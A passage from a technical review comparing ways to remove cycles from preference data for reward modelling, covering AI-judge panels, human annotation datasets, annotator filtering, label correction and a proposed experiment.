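Pooling first scored highest and repairing first scored lowest under all five methods, with gaps of 2.7 to 9.1 points between them. The four judges averaged 66.2 when each one's preferences were repaired and used alone, so repairing first made the panel only slightly better than a typical member. Pooling without repair used the same four judges and scored 3.5 points higher than repairing first, so weak judges can't fully explain the low score.

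Each figure averages three runs, with no measure of spread. If the 30 models are treated as a sample, a single correlation of this size has a standard error of about 9 points, although the error in the gaps between procedures is smaller because every procedure ranked the same models on the same questions. The target ranking also comes from an AI judge, GPT-4. That ranking correlates well with human votes, but a procedure could score highly here by sharing GPT-4's biases.

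### Choosing the best of ten responses

In the second experiment, Qwen2-72B wrote ten responses to each question in five benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, general instructions and multi-step research. Three much smaller judges, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, then chose the best response.

| Way of choosing | Average score over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| One response at random | 51.29 |
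| Best small judge alone, repaired | 53.61 |
| Majority vote of the three judges | 53.73 |
| Pool without repair | 54.87 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge, repaired | 55.02 |
| Pool first | 56.98 |

Repairing the pooled votes improved the score on every benchmark, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues report that repairing first did worse than pooling first, however they combined the rankings, but they show this only in a chart. In an earlier version of the paper, pooling first scored 56.05 instead of 56.98, a difference of 0.93 points, which is almost half the 2.1-point benefit of the repair. The model-ranking figures didn't change between versions.

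A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the comparisons of one judge, Qwen2-72B, averaged 53.88 without any repair, against 55.02 for the repaired graph. Repair's whole advantage came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where it scored 68.90 and Bradley-Terry scored 62.83. Bradley-Terry was ahead by an average of 0.1 points across the other four benchmarks. This is weak evidence that removing one judge's cycles improves on the scores that a standard reward model would learn from the same comparisons. The experiment did not include a Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled votes of the three small judges, which would have been the closest match to ordinary RLHF.

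A third experiment used pool first to choose training data. The three small judges picked the best of eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on their choices. On AlpacaEval, the model won 53.5% of comparisons, compared with 47.1% when trained on random choices and 51.1% when trained on the choices of ContraSolver, a method that looks for contradictions in one judge's preferences. The experiment didn't include repair first or pooling without repair, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the repair and how much from having several judges.

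### The order or the conversion to rankings?

Hu and colleagues' first explanation for the poor results of repair is that turning each judge's graph into a ranking loses information. That loss would come from the conversion, and a developer can repair each judge's comparisons without converting them into a ranking.

Converting a judge's graph into a ranking discards how strongly she preferred one response to another, if the graph recorded this. It also fills in every missing comparison. If a judge prefers A to B and calls the other two pairs ties, her ranking is still A, B, C, with B above C because ties are broken alphabetically. Filling in comparisons probably matters more in these experiments, since each judge adds at most 1 to the weight of any arrow.

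A small example shows how the conversion can decide the outcome. Suppose one judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a second has the opposite cycle, and a third ranks the responses C, B, A. The program breaks every tie in favour of the response listed first. All three responses have equal surpluses in each cycle, so the program places A first for both cyclic judges. It deletes "C over A" for the first judge, which leaves the ranking A, B, C, and "B over A" for the second, which leaves A, C, B.

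| Procedure | A against B | B against C | A against C | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool first | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | C, B, A |
| Repair each judge, keep the remaining votes, pool and repair again | 1–1 | 1–2 | 1–1 | C, A, B |
| Repair each judge, convert to rankings and combine | 2–1 | 1–2 | 2–1 | A, C, B |

The repairs in the bottom two rows delete the same two votes. In the middle row, each affected pair has one vote fewer, and C stays first. In the bottom row, the conversion replaces each deleted vote with its opposite, so the repair becomes a flip. A then comes first, although most judges preferred both B and C to A.

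The experiments lack two controls. The first is the procedure in the middle row, which repairs each judge's graph, keeps the remaining arrows at their original weights, adds them up, and then uses the same repair and ranking rule as pool first. Any difference from pool first would come from the earlier repair alone. The second could convert each judge's unrepaired comparisons to a ranking by win total, which would show how much worse the conversion makes the results when no cycles are removed. Without these controls, the results of Hu and colleagues favour pool first over only one particular form of repair first.

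The comparison with no repair also depends on the ranking rule. Responses that can all reach one another along the arrows have equal counts in step 4. When judges disagree about a pair, arrows run in both directions, so a pool with many split votes could contain a large group of tied responses. If the procedure without repair used the same rule, it would often have broken these ties alphabetically. Win totals or Bradley-Terry scores would usually separate the tied responses without any repair.

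### What the recovery theorem assumes

Hu and colleagues also prove that pool first can recover a true order from noisy judges. In their model, each judge reverses each true preference with the same probability, 0.5 − ε for some positive ε, and all errors are independent. If the true order ranks every pair, N judges recover it with probability at least

1 − 2m e^(−Nε²/2),

where m is the number of pairs. If some pairs have no true preference, a further term covers the arrows that judges add between them at random.

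The guarantee needs far larger panels than the three or four judges used in the experiments. With ten responses, which form 45 pairs, and judges who are wrong 20% of the time, the formula gives a probability above zero only with about 100 judges, and reaches 95% with 167. The formula is a cautious lower bound, so the smaller panels may still do well, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

The proof gives little support to removing cycles either. When every pair has a true preference, the proof works by showing that the majority is probably right on every pair. If it is, the majorities contain no cycle, step 3 deletes only minority votes, and a simple majority vote would have recovered the same order.

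Repairing first can also succeed under these assumptions. Suppose there are three responses, judges have a 20% error rate, and each judge's cycles are broken by reversing a random answer. The repaired answers are right 77% of the time for neighbouring responses and 83% for the top and bottom ones, so the majority of a large enough panel would be right on every pair. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either order.

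Independence is the most doubtful assumption for AI judges, because models trained on similar data may share biases. Suppose a worse response is longer, and each judge has a 60% chance of preferring it for that reason. A majority of three judges would choose it about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 judges about 98% of the time, so a larger panel makes the mistake more likely. Checking for cycles would not reveal the bias, because a judge who always prefers longer responses has a consistent ranking.

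Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method risks promoting a "majority view" and treating real disagreement as noise. They tried weighting their three small judges by accuracy, an approach similar to the reliability models discussed earlier, but this raised the average response-selection score only from 56.05 to 56.23.

### Removing cycles during reinforcement learning

*Voting with the Graph* uses a method called Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR) to test whether removing cycles improves later training. Most of its experiments used a single judge, Qwen3-32B, so they involved no pooling and can't show whether it is better to repair cycles before or after pooling.

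The training data were 1,000 user queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each query, the model being trained wrote several responses and the judge compared every pair. TCR ordered the responses with the same greedy procedure as PGED and deleted the backward arrows. It set each response's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, scaled relative to the other responses to that query, and used no separate reward model.

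The table compares TCR with other ways of handling the judge's comparisons. The trained model was Qwen3-14B, and the score is its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

| Treatment | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Win rate, no repair | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random removal | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reversal instead of removal | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
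| Plackett-Luce | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR's win rate was 1.3 points higher than the win rate without repair, a gap of about two standard errors. With a smaller trained model, Qwen3-8B, the gap was 0.6 points, or about one standard error. TCR also did better on both turns of MT-Bench with both models. But on WritingBench it was only slightly ahead with the larger model and slightly behind with the smaller one.

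In a further test with four different judge prompts, TCR's win rate was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than the unrepaired win rate with every prompt. The main experiment had also used one of these prompts with the same trained model. Both scores were about a point lower the second time, but the gap was 1.2 points, close to the original 1.3. The repeated advantage makes a small benefit from the repair plausible, though the scores vary by about as much as the benefit.

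The HodgeRank result is another reason for caution about TCR's lead over the win rate. If the judge compares every pair, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to wins minus losses, with a tie counting as zero. A win rate that counts a tie as half a win differs from these scores only by a constant offset and scale, which normalizing rewards within each group removes. The two methods should therefore give the same rewards, but their results in the table differ by 0.9 points. Chance or a different treatment of ties must explain that gap, and either could also explain part of TCR's lead.

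Reversing arrows did worse than deleting them. *Voting with the Graph* takes this as a sign that cycles come from uncertainty, because discarding a doubtful comparison is then safer than asserting its opposite. Reversal and no repair differed by only 0.6 points, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Plackett-Luce, which is equivalent to Bradley-Terry when responses are compared in pairs, scored almost the same as unrepaired win rates.

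### Removing cycles from a judge's training data

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used repair when training the judge itself. They had a strong model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare 14 language models' responses to AlpacaEval instructions, and trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its verdicts. Again, the preferences came from only one source, so the experiment tests repair but not whether to do it before or after pooling.

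Qwen2.5-Max judged each pair twice, once with the responses in each order, because AI judges often favour a response because of its position. If the two verdicts conflicted, the researchers counted the pair as a tie. They then looked for groups of responses in which a chain of wins or ties led from every response to every other. Within each group, they estimated a ranking from the number of wins, rebuilt all the preferences to fit it, and kept only the original verdicts that agreed with the rebuilt ones. This left about 80% of the data.

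Ranking responses by wins causes the filter to remove a lone cycle of three entirely. Each response has one win, so all three rebuilt preferences are ties, and none of the judge's original verdicts matches them. In larger groups, the filter tends to keep a response's wins over responses with fewer wins and discard its losses to them.

Training on the filtered data reduced the share of responses in cyclic groups from 64.28% to 50.50%, but raised agreement with human annotators by only 0.6 percentage points and rank correlation with human rankings by 0.01. For comparison, Qwen2.5-Max agreed with people on 68.9% of about 2,500 human-annotated samples, and a rate measured on that many samples has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The repair therefore made the smaller judge much more consistent without clearly making it more accurate. A judge can become consistent by applying a bias more uniformly,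 so a fall in cycles alone is poor evidence of better judgments.

### How often AI judges give cyclic answers

Published cycle rates for AI judges range from about 2% to 68%, partly because they measure different things. *Voting with the Graph* reports the share of prompts with at least one cycle among four responses. This share was between 5% and 9% for recent models on RewardBench 2, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Hu and colleagues used the same measure with ten responses and the older GPT-4o, and found cycles for 38% of mathematics problems and 64% of programming problems.

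The number of responses could explain much of this difference. Suppose a judge has a fixed ranking but makes independent errors on 2% of pairs. It gives at least one cycle 5.8% of the time with four responses, and 51.5% of the time with ten. Ten responses require 45 comparisons, and almost any error on a pair that isn't adjacent in the judge's ranking creates a cycle. The type of question may matter too, since several of ten programs may be equally correct, leaving the judge with no real preference between them.

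Yu and colleagues found that 67.96% of responses were in cyclic groups when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge, but their measure also counts some cycles that include ties. If a judge prefers A to B but rates C as equal to both, the result counts as non-transitive because ties lead from B through C back to A. Someone who notices only large differences in quality could reasonably give these answers. Verdicts that change with the order of presentation also count as ties, so a bias towards one position can raise the rate.

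*Voting with the Graph* tried different prompts for the same judge, Qwen3-32B, and found more cycles with the more accurate prompts, so a low cycle rate does not necessarily mean a judge is good.

| Prompt | Prompts with a cycle among four responses | Accuracy on pairs with a clear verdict |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | 6.7% | 85.7% |
| P5 | 6.3% | 84.2% |
| P3 | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| P4 | 2.3% | 76.8% |

According to the paper, a cautious prompt produces fewer cycles because it produces more ties, which leave fewer comparisons to form a cycle. A developer who chose the prompt with the fewest cycles would have picked the least accurate one. Changing prompts also may not remove cycles. Yu and colleagues describe earlier work that tried six templates and found only limited improvement.

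### Why judges may differ from people

The same cycle can have different causes in a person and in an AI judge. Yu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked its most likely next word instead of drawing one at random. Random sampling therefore can't explain most of the cycles they found. The judge may instead react to small differences in wording, or weigh different qualities in different pairs. Repeating a question can help to identify people's slips, but it would be a poor way to identify the judge's errors because the judge would mostly give the same answer again.

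Removing a cycle from a person's preferences could override a real preference, but developers use an AI judge to predict which response people would prefer. They can therefore treat the judge's cycles as measurement errors if repair makes its predictions more accurate. The ELSPR result suggests that developers need to check any such improvement against human judgments, since the number of cycles can fall sharply with little gain in agreement.

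AI panels also differ from human datasets in how many comparisons each annotator makes. In the PGED response-selection experiment, each judge could give 45 comparisons for a single question, so one judge's preferences could contain many cycles. Human annotators often judge only one pair per prompt, which leaves no cycles to repair before pooling. If pooling first works better with a panel of three or four AI judges, that is therefore only indirect evidence about a dataset built from many people who each compare a few responses.

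## Studies of human preference datasets

Human preferences would be more direct evidence than AI judges' preferences on whether to repair cycles before or after pooling, but few human datasets include the necessary data. Finding a cycle in one annotator's preferences requires that person's separate answers on all three pairs of three responses to the same prompt, and the dataset must identify who gave each answer.

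### Which datasets could contain individual cycles

| Dataset | What one person gives | Does it identify annotators? | Could one person's answers form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Ratings of several responses, from 1 to 100 | Yes | No, unless she rates a response twice |
| MultiPref | Choices between two responses | Yes | Only where she judged three linked pairs |
| HelpSteer2 | Ratings of two responses | No | No |
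| HelpSteer3 | A choice between two responses | No | No |
| OpenAI summarisation comparisons | Choices between two summaries | Yes | Only where she judged three linked pairs |
| Chatbot Arena votes | A choice between two responses | Yes | No |
| SHP-2 | Votes on forum comments | No | No |
| PreferRead | A choice between two responses | Yes | No |

Ratings can't form a cycle, but a rater's opinions may shift in a way that would produce one if she compared the responses in pairs. Suppose a PRISM participant rates A 60, B 50 and C 45. If her opinion of A fell from 60 to 40 before she compared it with C, she would choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A.

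MultiPref is more promising for finding cycles in individual annotators' preferences. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, each with an identifier. However, it averages about two comparisons per prompt, and checking three responses for a cycle takes three, so complete sets are probably uncommon. OpenAI's summarisation data also identify the worker behind each choice and include several summaries of many posts. A search for individual cycles there is possible in principle if enough workers judged all three pairings of the same summaries.

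*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) merges three sources into 1.3 million human preferences about long answers. One source is a Chatbot Arena release with 33,000 conversations, in which a user votes between two models' responses. The release also has 3,300 expert judgments of several models' answers to a fixed set of questions. An expert could have judged three linked pairs among these answers, but this would be rare because each expert made so few judgments.

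Another source, SHP-2, contains preferences derived from forum scores. A comment counts as preferred over another if it appeared later but has a higher score. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, even the pooled preferences can't form a cycle. Jahan and colleagues tested for transitivity in AI evaluators rather than in people.

No count of individual annotators' cycles appears to have been published for any of these datasets. Huang and colleagues, who proposed the hybrid preference model described earlier, constructed cycles artificially from UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt and separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They picked three responses that each beat the next on a different quality. This gives a model cycles to learn, but it doesn't show how often a person would switch criteria in that way.

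### An estimate from repeated comparisons

Repeated comparisons allow a rough guess at the missing count. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

If each person has a fixed ranking and errs independently at the same rate on every pair, the cycle rate is half the disagreement rate, by the formulas given earlier. A disagreement rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20% and cycles in 16% of complete sets of three.

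Sampling error on 75 comparisons would alone allow a range of 11% to 21%, and ten people are a small sample of annotators. The estimate also assumes that every change was a slip. Still, if one set in six contained a cycle and a hard repair flipped one answer in each cycle, the repair would change only about 5% of the comparisons.

### Unstable ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

The most detailed study of self-contradiction in this kind of data is *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026). They argue that developers should check whether answers reflect preferences at all before deciding how to pool them. Their evidence comes from PRISM and from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

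The researchers used text embeddings to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

Both figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. The PRISM search matched only prompts, and just 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had essentially identical responses. In the others, the person may have liked one response more. An appendix uses a wider pool of PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold and reports gaps of 15 points in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%). PRISM participants rate several responses to the same opening prompt, so many of these gaps could be ordinary preferences.

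The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers coded four of these pairs as differing in ways that should affect the rating, such as how graphic the requested content is. In 106 cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in one of these four pairs differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. The researchers' later analysis counts these cases as consistent.

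The other three pairs, which make the same request in different words, are a better test. In 16.7% of 281 cases, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. But the average rating also fell by 14.9 points between those two wordings, so people may have seen a real difference between them.

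The strictest test used 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave different ratings to the same response from the same model. The ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100.

| Ghafouri and colleagues' explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person had no real opinion | 25 |
| The person formed a preference on the spot, from whatever stood out | 14 |
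| The person misread the response or the task | 4 |
| The person had a real but unsettled view | 1 |

These explanations are the researchers' interpretations, based partly on whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. It is therefore unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges are in the top row. The analysis included only inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't measure how common each explanation is among annotations in general.

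The top row affects which repair to choose. If an annotator had no opinion, neither answer is correct, and a hard repair would replace one arbitrary choice with another. Ties would describe her preferences better, and a Bradley-Terry fit already treats her cycle as ties.

### Removing inconsistent annotators before pooling

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens if a developer acts on individuals before pooling. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

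inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many of her ratings picked at random.

A ratio of 0.5 means her ratings within a theme vary half as much as a random selection of her ratings would. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference.

Annotators with higher ratios, who were less consistent, gave lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65). Those below the median ratio rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those above it. If the two groups were the same size and rated the same prompts, removing the less consistent group would raise the overall average by half this gap, or about 6.6 points.

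The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the label changed for 17 prompts when the simulation drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when it drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be 11%. The two counts together come to 18.7%, so the published percentage may combine both comparisons.

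Some of these changes could come from using half as many annotators. PluriHarms uses prompts chosen because they were likely to divide people, and on a closely divided prompt, a random half of the annotators might have a different majority from the full group. The simulation did not include a random half as a control. The correlation with harm ratings is stronger evidence that selecting annotators by consistency would shift the labels in one direction.

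Removing less consistent annotators could change the reward. Suppose ten people compare a refusal with a helpful answer to a risky prompt. The five more consistent people prefer the refusal by 4 to 1, and the other five prefer the answer by 3 to 2. Pooling all ten gives the refusal 6 votes to 4 and a reward 0.41 higher than the answer's. Removing the less consistent five raises the gap to 1.39. Repairing cycles would not change the votes on this pair.

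Removing annotators is much less precise than repairing their answers, since it also discards their votes on pairs where they were consistent. The inconsistency ratio reflects how much an annotator's ratings vary, not how many contradictions they contain. If the privacy prompts range from harmless to dangerous, an annotator who notices this will rate them very differently and may get a high ratio, while one who rates them all at 80 will get a ratio of zero.

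The study's statistics also weaken the case for removing annotators. In its model of the PluriHarms ratios, differences between harm themes account for about half of the variance, and lasting differences between annotators account for only about 11%. Age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted the ratios. An annotator who is inconsistent on one theme may be consistent on another, so a developer might do better to re-examine the difficult themes than to remove annotators.

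Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve one. Their results support the narrower conclusion that inconsistent annotators can differ from other annotators in what they prefer as well as in how reliably they report it.

### Correcting labels after pooling

*Skywork-Reward-V2* instead corrects labels after pooling. It combines 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources without treating each annotator separately. The paper attributes the clusters of conflicting labels mentioned earlier to near-ties, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and groups of annotators who want different things.

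The correction had two stages. In the first, people carefully checked a small set of pairs with the help of search engines and AI models. The developers trained a reward model and found the checked pairs it predicted wrongly or with low confidence. They then retrieved similar unchecked pairs and had AI models relabel them, using human-checked examples as a guide. After eight rounds, this stage had covered roughly a million pairs.

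The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. The developers trained another reward model, the "gold" model, only on human-checked pairs. One of their filters kept a pair only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the AI judges or the best first-stage reward model. They also tried adding discarded pairs back with their labels reversed.

This method is closest to pooling before repair, but it changes labels that conflict with a gold model trained on better data, rather than searching for cycles or the nearest ranking. The filter can still remove cycles because the gold model gives each response a single score, and the labels kept for a prompt can't form a cycle if they all agree with those scores. About 5 million pairs passed the filter.

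The same property would erase a Condorcet cycle among individually consistent annotators, and the pipeline cannot distinguish such a cycle from one person's mistake. Its developers acknowledge that their annotation rules may not fully capture minority preferences, and that a single reward model may favour some kinds of response.

In their experiments, the correction as a whole clearly helped. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncorrected pairs didn't improve on the initial reward model, but adding filtered pairs did, and adding reversed pairs improved it further. Among the final 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on 26 million kept pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, and the one that also used reversed pairs averaged 88.6.

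In the earlier TCR experiment, by contrast, reversing a judge's comparisons led to slightly lower scores than deleting them. The two results are compatible because TCR's guess about which comparison was wrong was based only on the judge's own graph, while Skywork's developers had human-checked labels. In the developers' own check, 92% of the reversed labels and 86% of the kept ones agreed with human judgment.

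Further experiments tested parts of the first stage. Having AI models filter the added pairs without human examples improved the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3 points over the initial model. The quality of the human checking mattered too:

| Human checking | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (initial reward model) | 71.0 |
| Annotators see only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
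| Annotators also see a description of what the user wants | 72.1 |
| Annotators also follow the full procedure and use search and AI tools | 74.2 |

The three groups of annotations covered different sets of pairs, and this difference had already produced scores up to 0.6 points apart. The 0.4-point gain in the second row could therefore be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is too large to be.

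None of these experiments isolates the effect of removing cycles, because the pipeline also corrects false claims, faulty code and other bad labels that may be unrelated to cycles. The developers also did not compare it with a version that repaired each annotator's answers before pooling. The results are good evidence for checking doubtful labels against reliable outside information, but only weak evidence for pooling before repair.

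*WorldPM* (2025), a study of reward models trained on forum votes, suggests that the benefit also depends on the data's source. Filtering Quora preferences with an existing reward model raised the trained model's RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4, but filtering StackExchange preferences the same way raised it only from 84.4 to 84.9. In a larger test on 2 million StackExchange pairs, even filtering with two strong reward models together brought no significant gain.

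### Training with estimated reliabilities

Huang, Zong and colleagues tested something closer to annotator-level filtering, but they trained language models directly instead of training a reward model. One of their methods was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the Bradley-Terry loss with a reward based on how much more likely the trained model is to produce a response than the original model was.

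The procedure, called RGPO, estimates how often each annotator reports A, B or a tie for each possible true answer. It then infers the most likely true answer for each pair, drops pairs where that answer is a tie, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The weighting is mild, since an evenly split pair still counts 57% as much as a unanimous one when the scaling setting is 1.

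The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref. Both scores are win rates in percent, and the AlpacaEval 2 score corrects for response length.

| Treatment of the annotations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Equal votes, least confident pairs removed | 36.08 | 45.20 |
| Weights for agreement only | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| Estimated reliabilities only | 37.48 | 45.40 |
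| Both (RGPO) | 38.30 | 46.60 |

Most of the improvement came from the estimated reliabilities. With a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B, RGPO raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.1 points but lowered its Arena-Hard score by the same amount, so the benefit was less consistent than it appears in the table.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from knowing who gave each answer. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so it trained on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. Dropping contested pairs could help even if the reliability estimates were poor.

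The results on HelpSteer2 strengthen this doubt. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang, Zong and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as one person. DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score still rose by 3.0 points, slightly more than the 2.8 points on MultiPref. They argue that the positions capture real differences in how people rated. Most of the gain could instead come from removing contested pairs, regardless of who judged them.

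*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to estimate attentiveness without asking anyone the same question twice. Users choose between responses from two models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's response more often, while a careless one will choose each about half the time. A developer could then filter out the careless users' choices. But someone who likes the weaker model's style would look careless even if she chose thoughtfully.

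Neither method repairs cycles, and neither study compares repair before pooling with repair after it. Hu and colleagues made that comparison, but only with AI judges.

### An experiment that could compare the orders

A direct test on people would need new data. One workable design would use 300 prompts with four responses each, so that overlapping cycles can help locate mistakes. Ten people would judge all six pairs of responses for each prompt, one pair at a time, with other prompts in between and the responses in random positions. They would judge the same pairs again several days later. If each person handled ten prompts, the study would need 300 annotators and 36,000 answers. It would cost $18,000 at 50 cents an answer, the rate in Ghafouri and colleagues' cost example.

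The interface could also record how people read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) did this for the PreferRead dataset by blurring the text and revealing only the part under the mouse pointer. Annotators often skipped the later parts of responses, and longer reading times were associated with lower agreement among annotators. If an annotator barely read a response in one of the comparisons that formed a cycle, researchers would have a reason to suspect that comparison.

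Before anyone trained a reward model, researchers could run a first test by repairing the answers from the first session and checking whether each changed answer matched what the same person said in the second. Suppose people have fixed rankings but answer against them by mistake 20% of the time. If one answer in a lone cycle of three were reversed at random, the later answer would match the original 56% of the time and the reversed one 44%. A repair whose changed answers matched no more than 44% of the time would be moving the data away from what people want.

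The main experiment would then train reward models on the first session's answers under several treatments:

| Treatment | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| No repair | It is the standard method. |
| Repair first | It removes individual cycles before pooling. |
| Pool first | It removes only the cycles that remain in the majorities. |
| Repair at both stages | It also removes pooled cycles that repair first leaves behind. |
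| Random reversals, as many as in repair first | It shows whether changing labels matters more than removing cycles. |
| Soft repair | It should give the same reward as no repair, so a difference would point to an error in the code. |

Every hard repair should reverse the fewest answers needed to rid the majorities of cycles. For a single annotator, each answer is its own majority, so this rule works both before and after pooling. Reversing answers instead of deleting them keeps the number of comparisons per pair constant. The researchers should break ties at random and repeat the whole procedure many times, because a fixed tie-breaking rule could favour some responses. Every reward model should start from the same weights and see the prompts in the same order.

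The test should use people who contributed nothing to the training data. They would judge pairs of responses to the original prompts and to new ones. The researchers would leave these judgments unrepaired, because repairing them would favour whichever reward model had learned from similar repairs. Accuracy would measure how often a reward model ranks responses as these people do. The Bradley-Terry loss would also reflect whether its reward gaps are the right size.

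The differences in accuracy may be small. If the reward models trained with repair before and after pooling disagreed on 4% of test pairs, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy with 80% power would take about 3,100 test comparisons, and more if each person contributed many of them. Prompts without cycles would get the same data under every treatment except the random reversals, so the researchers should also report results for the prompts that the repairs changed. Among those prompts, they could separate cycles that reappeared in the second session from cycles that didn't. If repairing before pooling works by removing slips, it should do best on the cycles that disappeared, but if it overrides preferences that people really hold, it should do worst on the cycles that came back.
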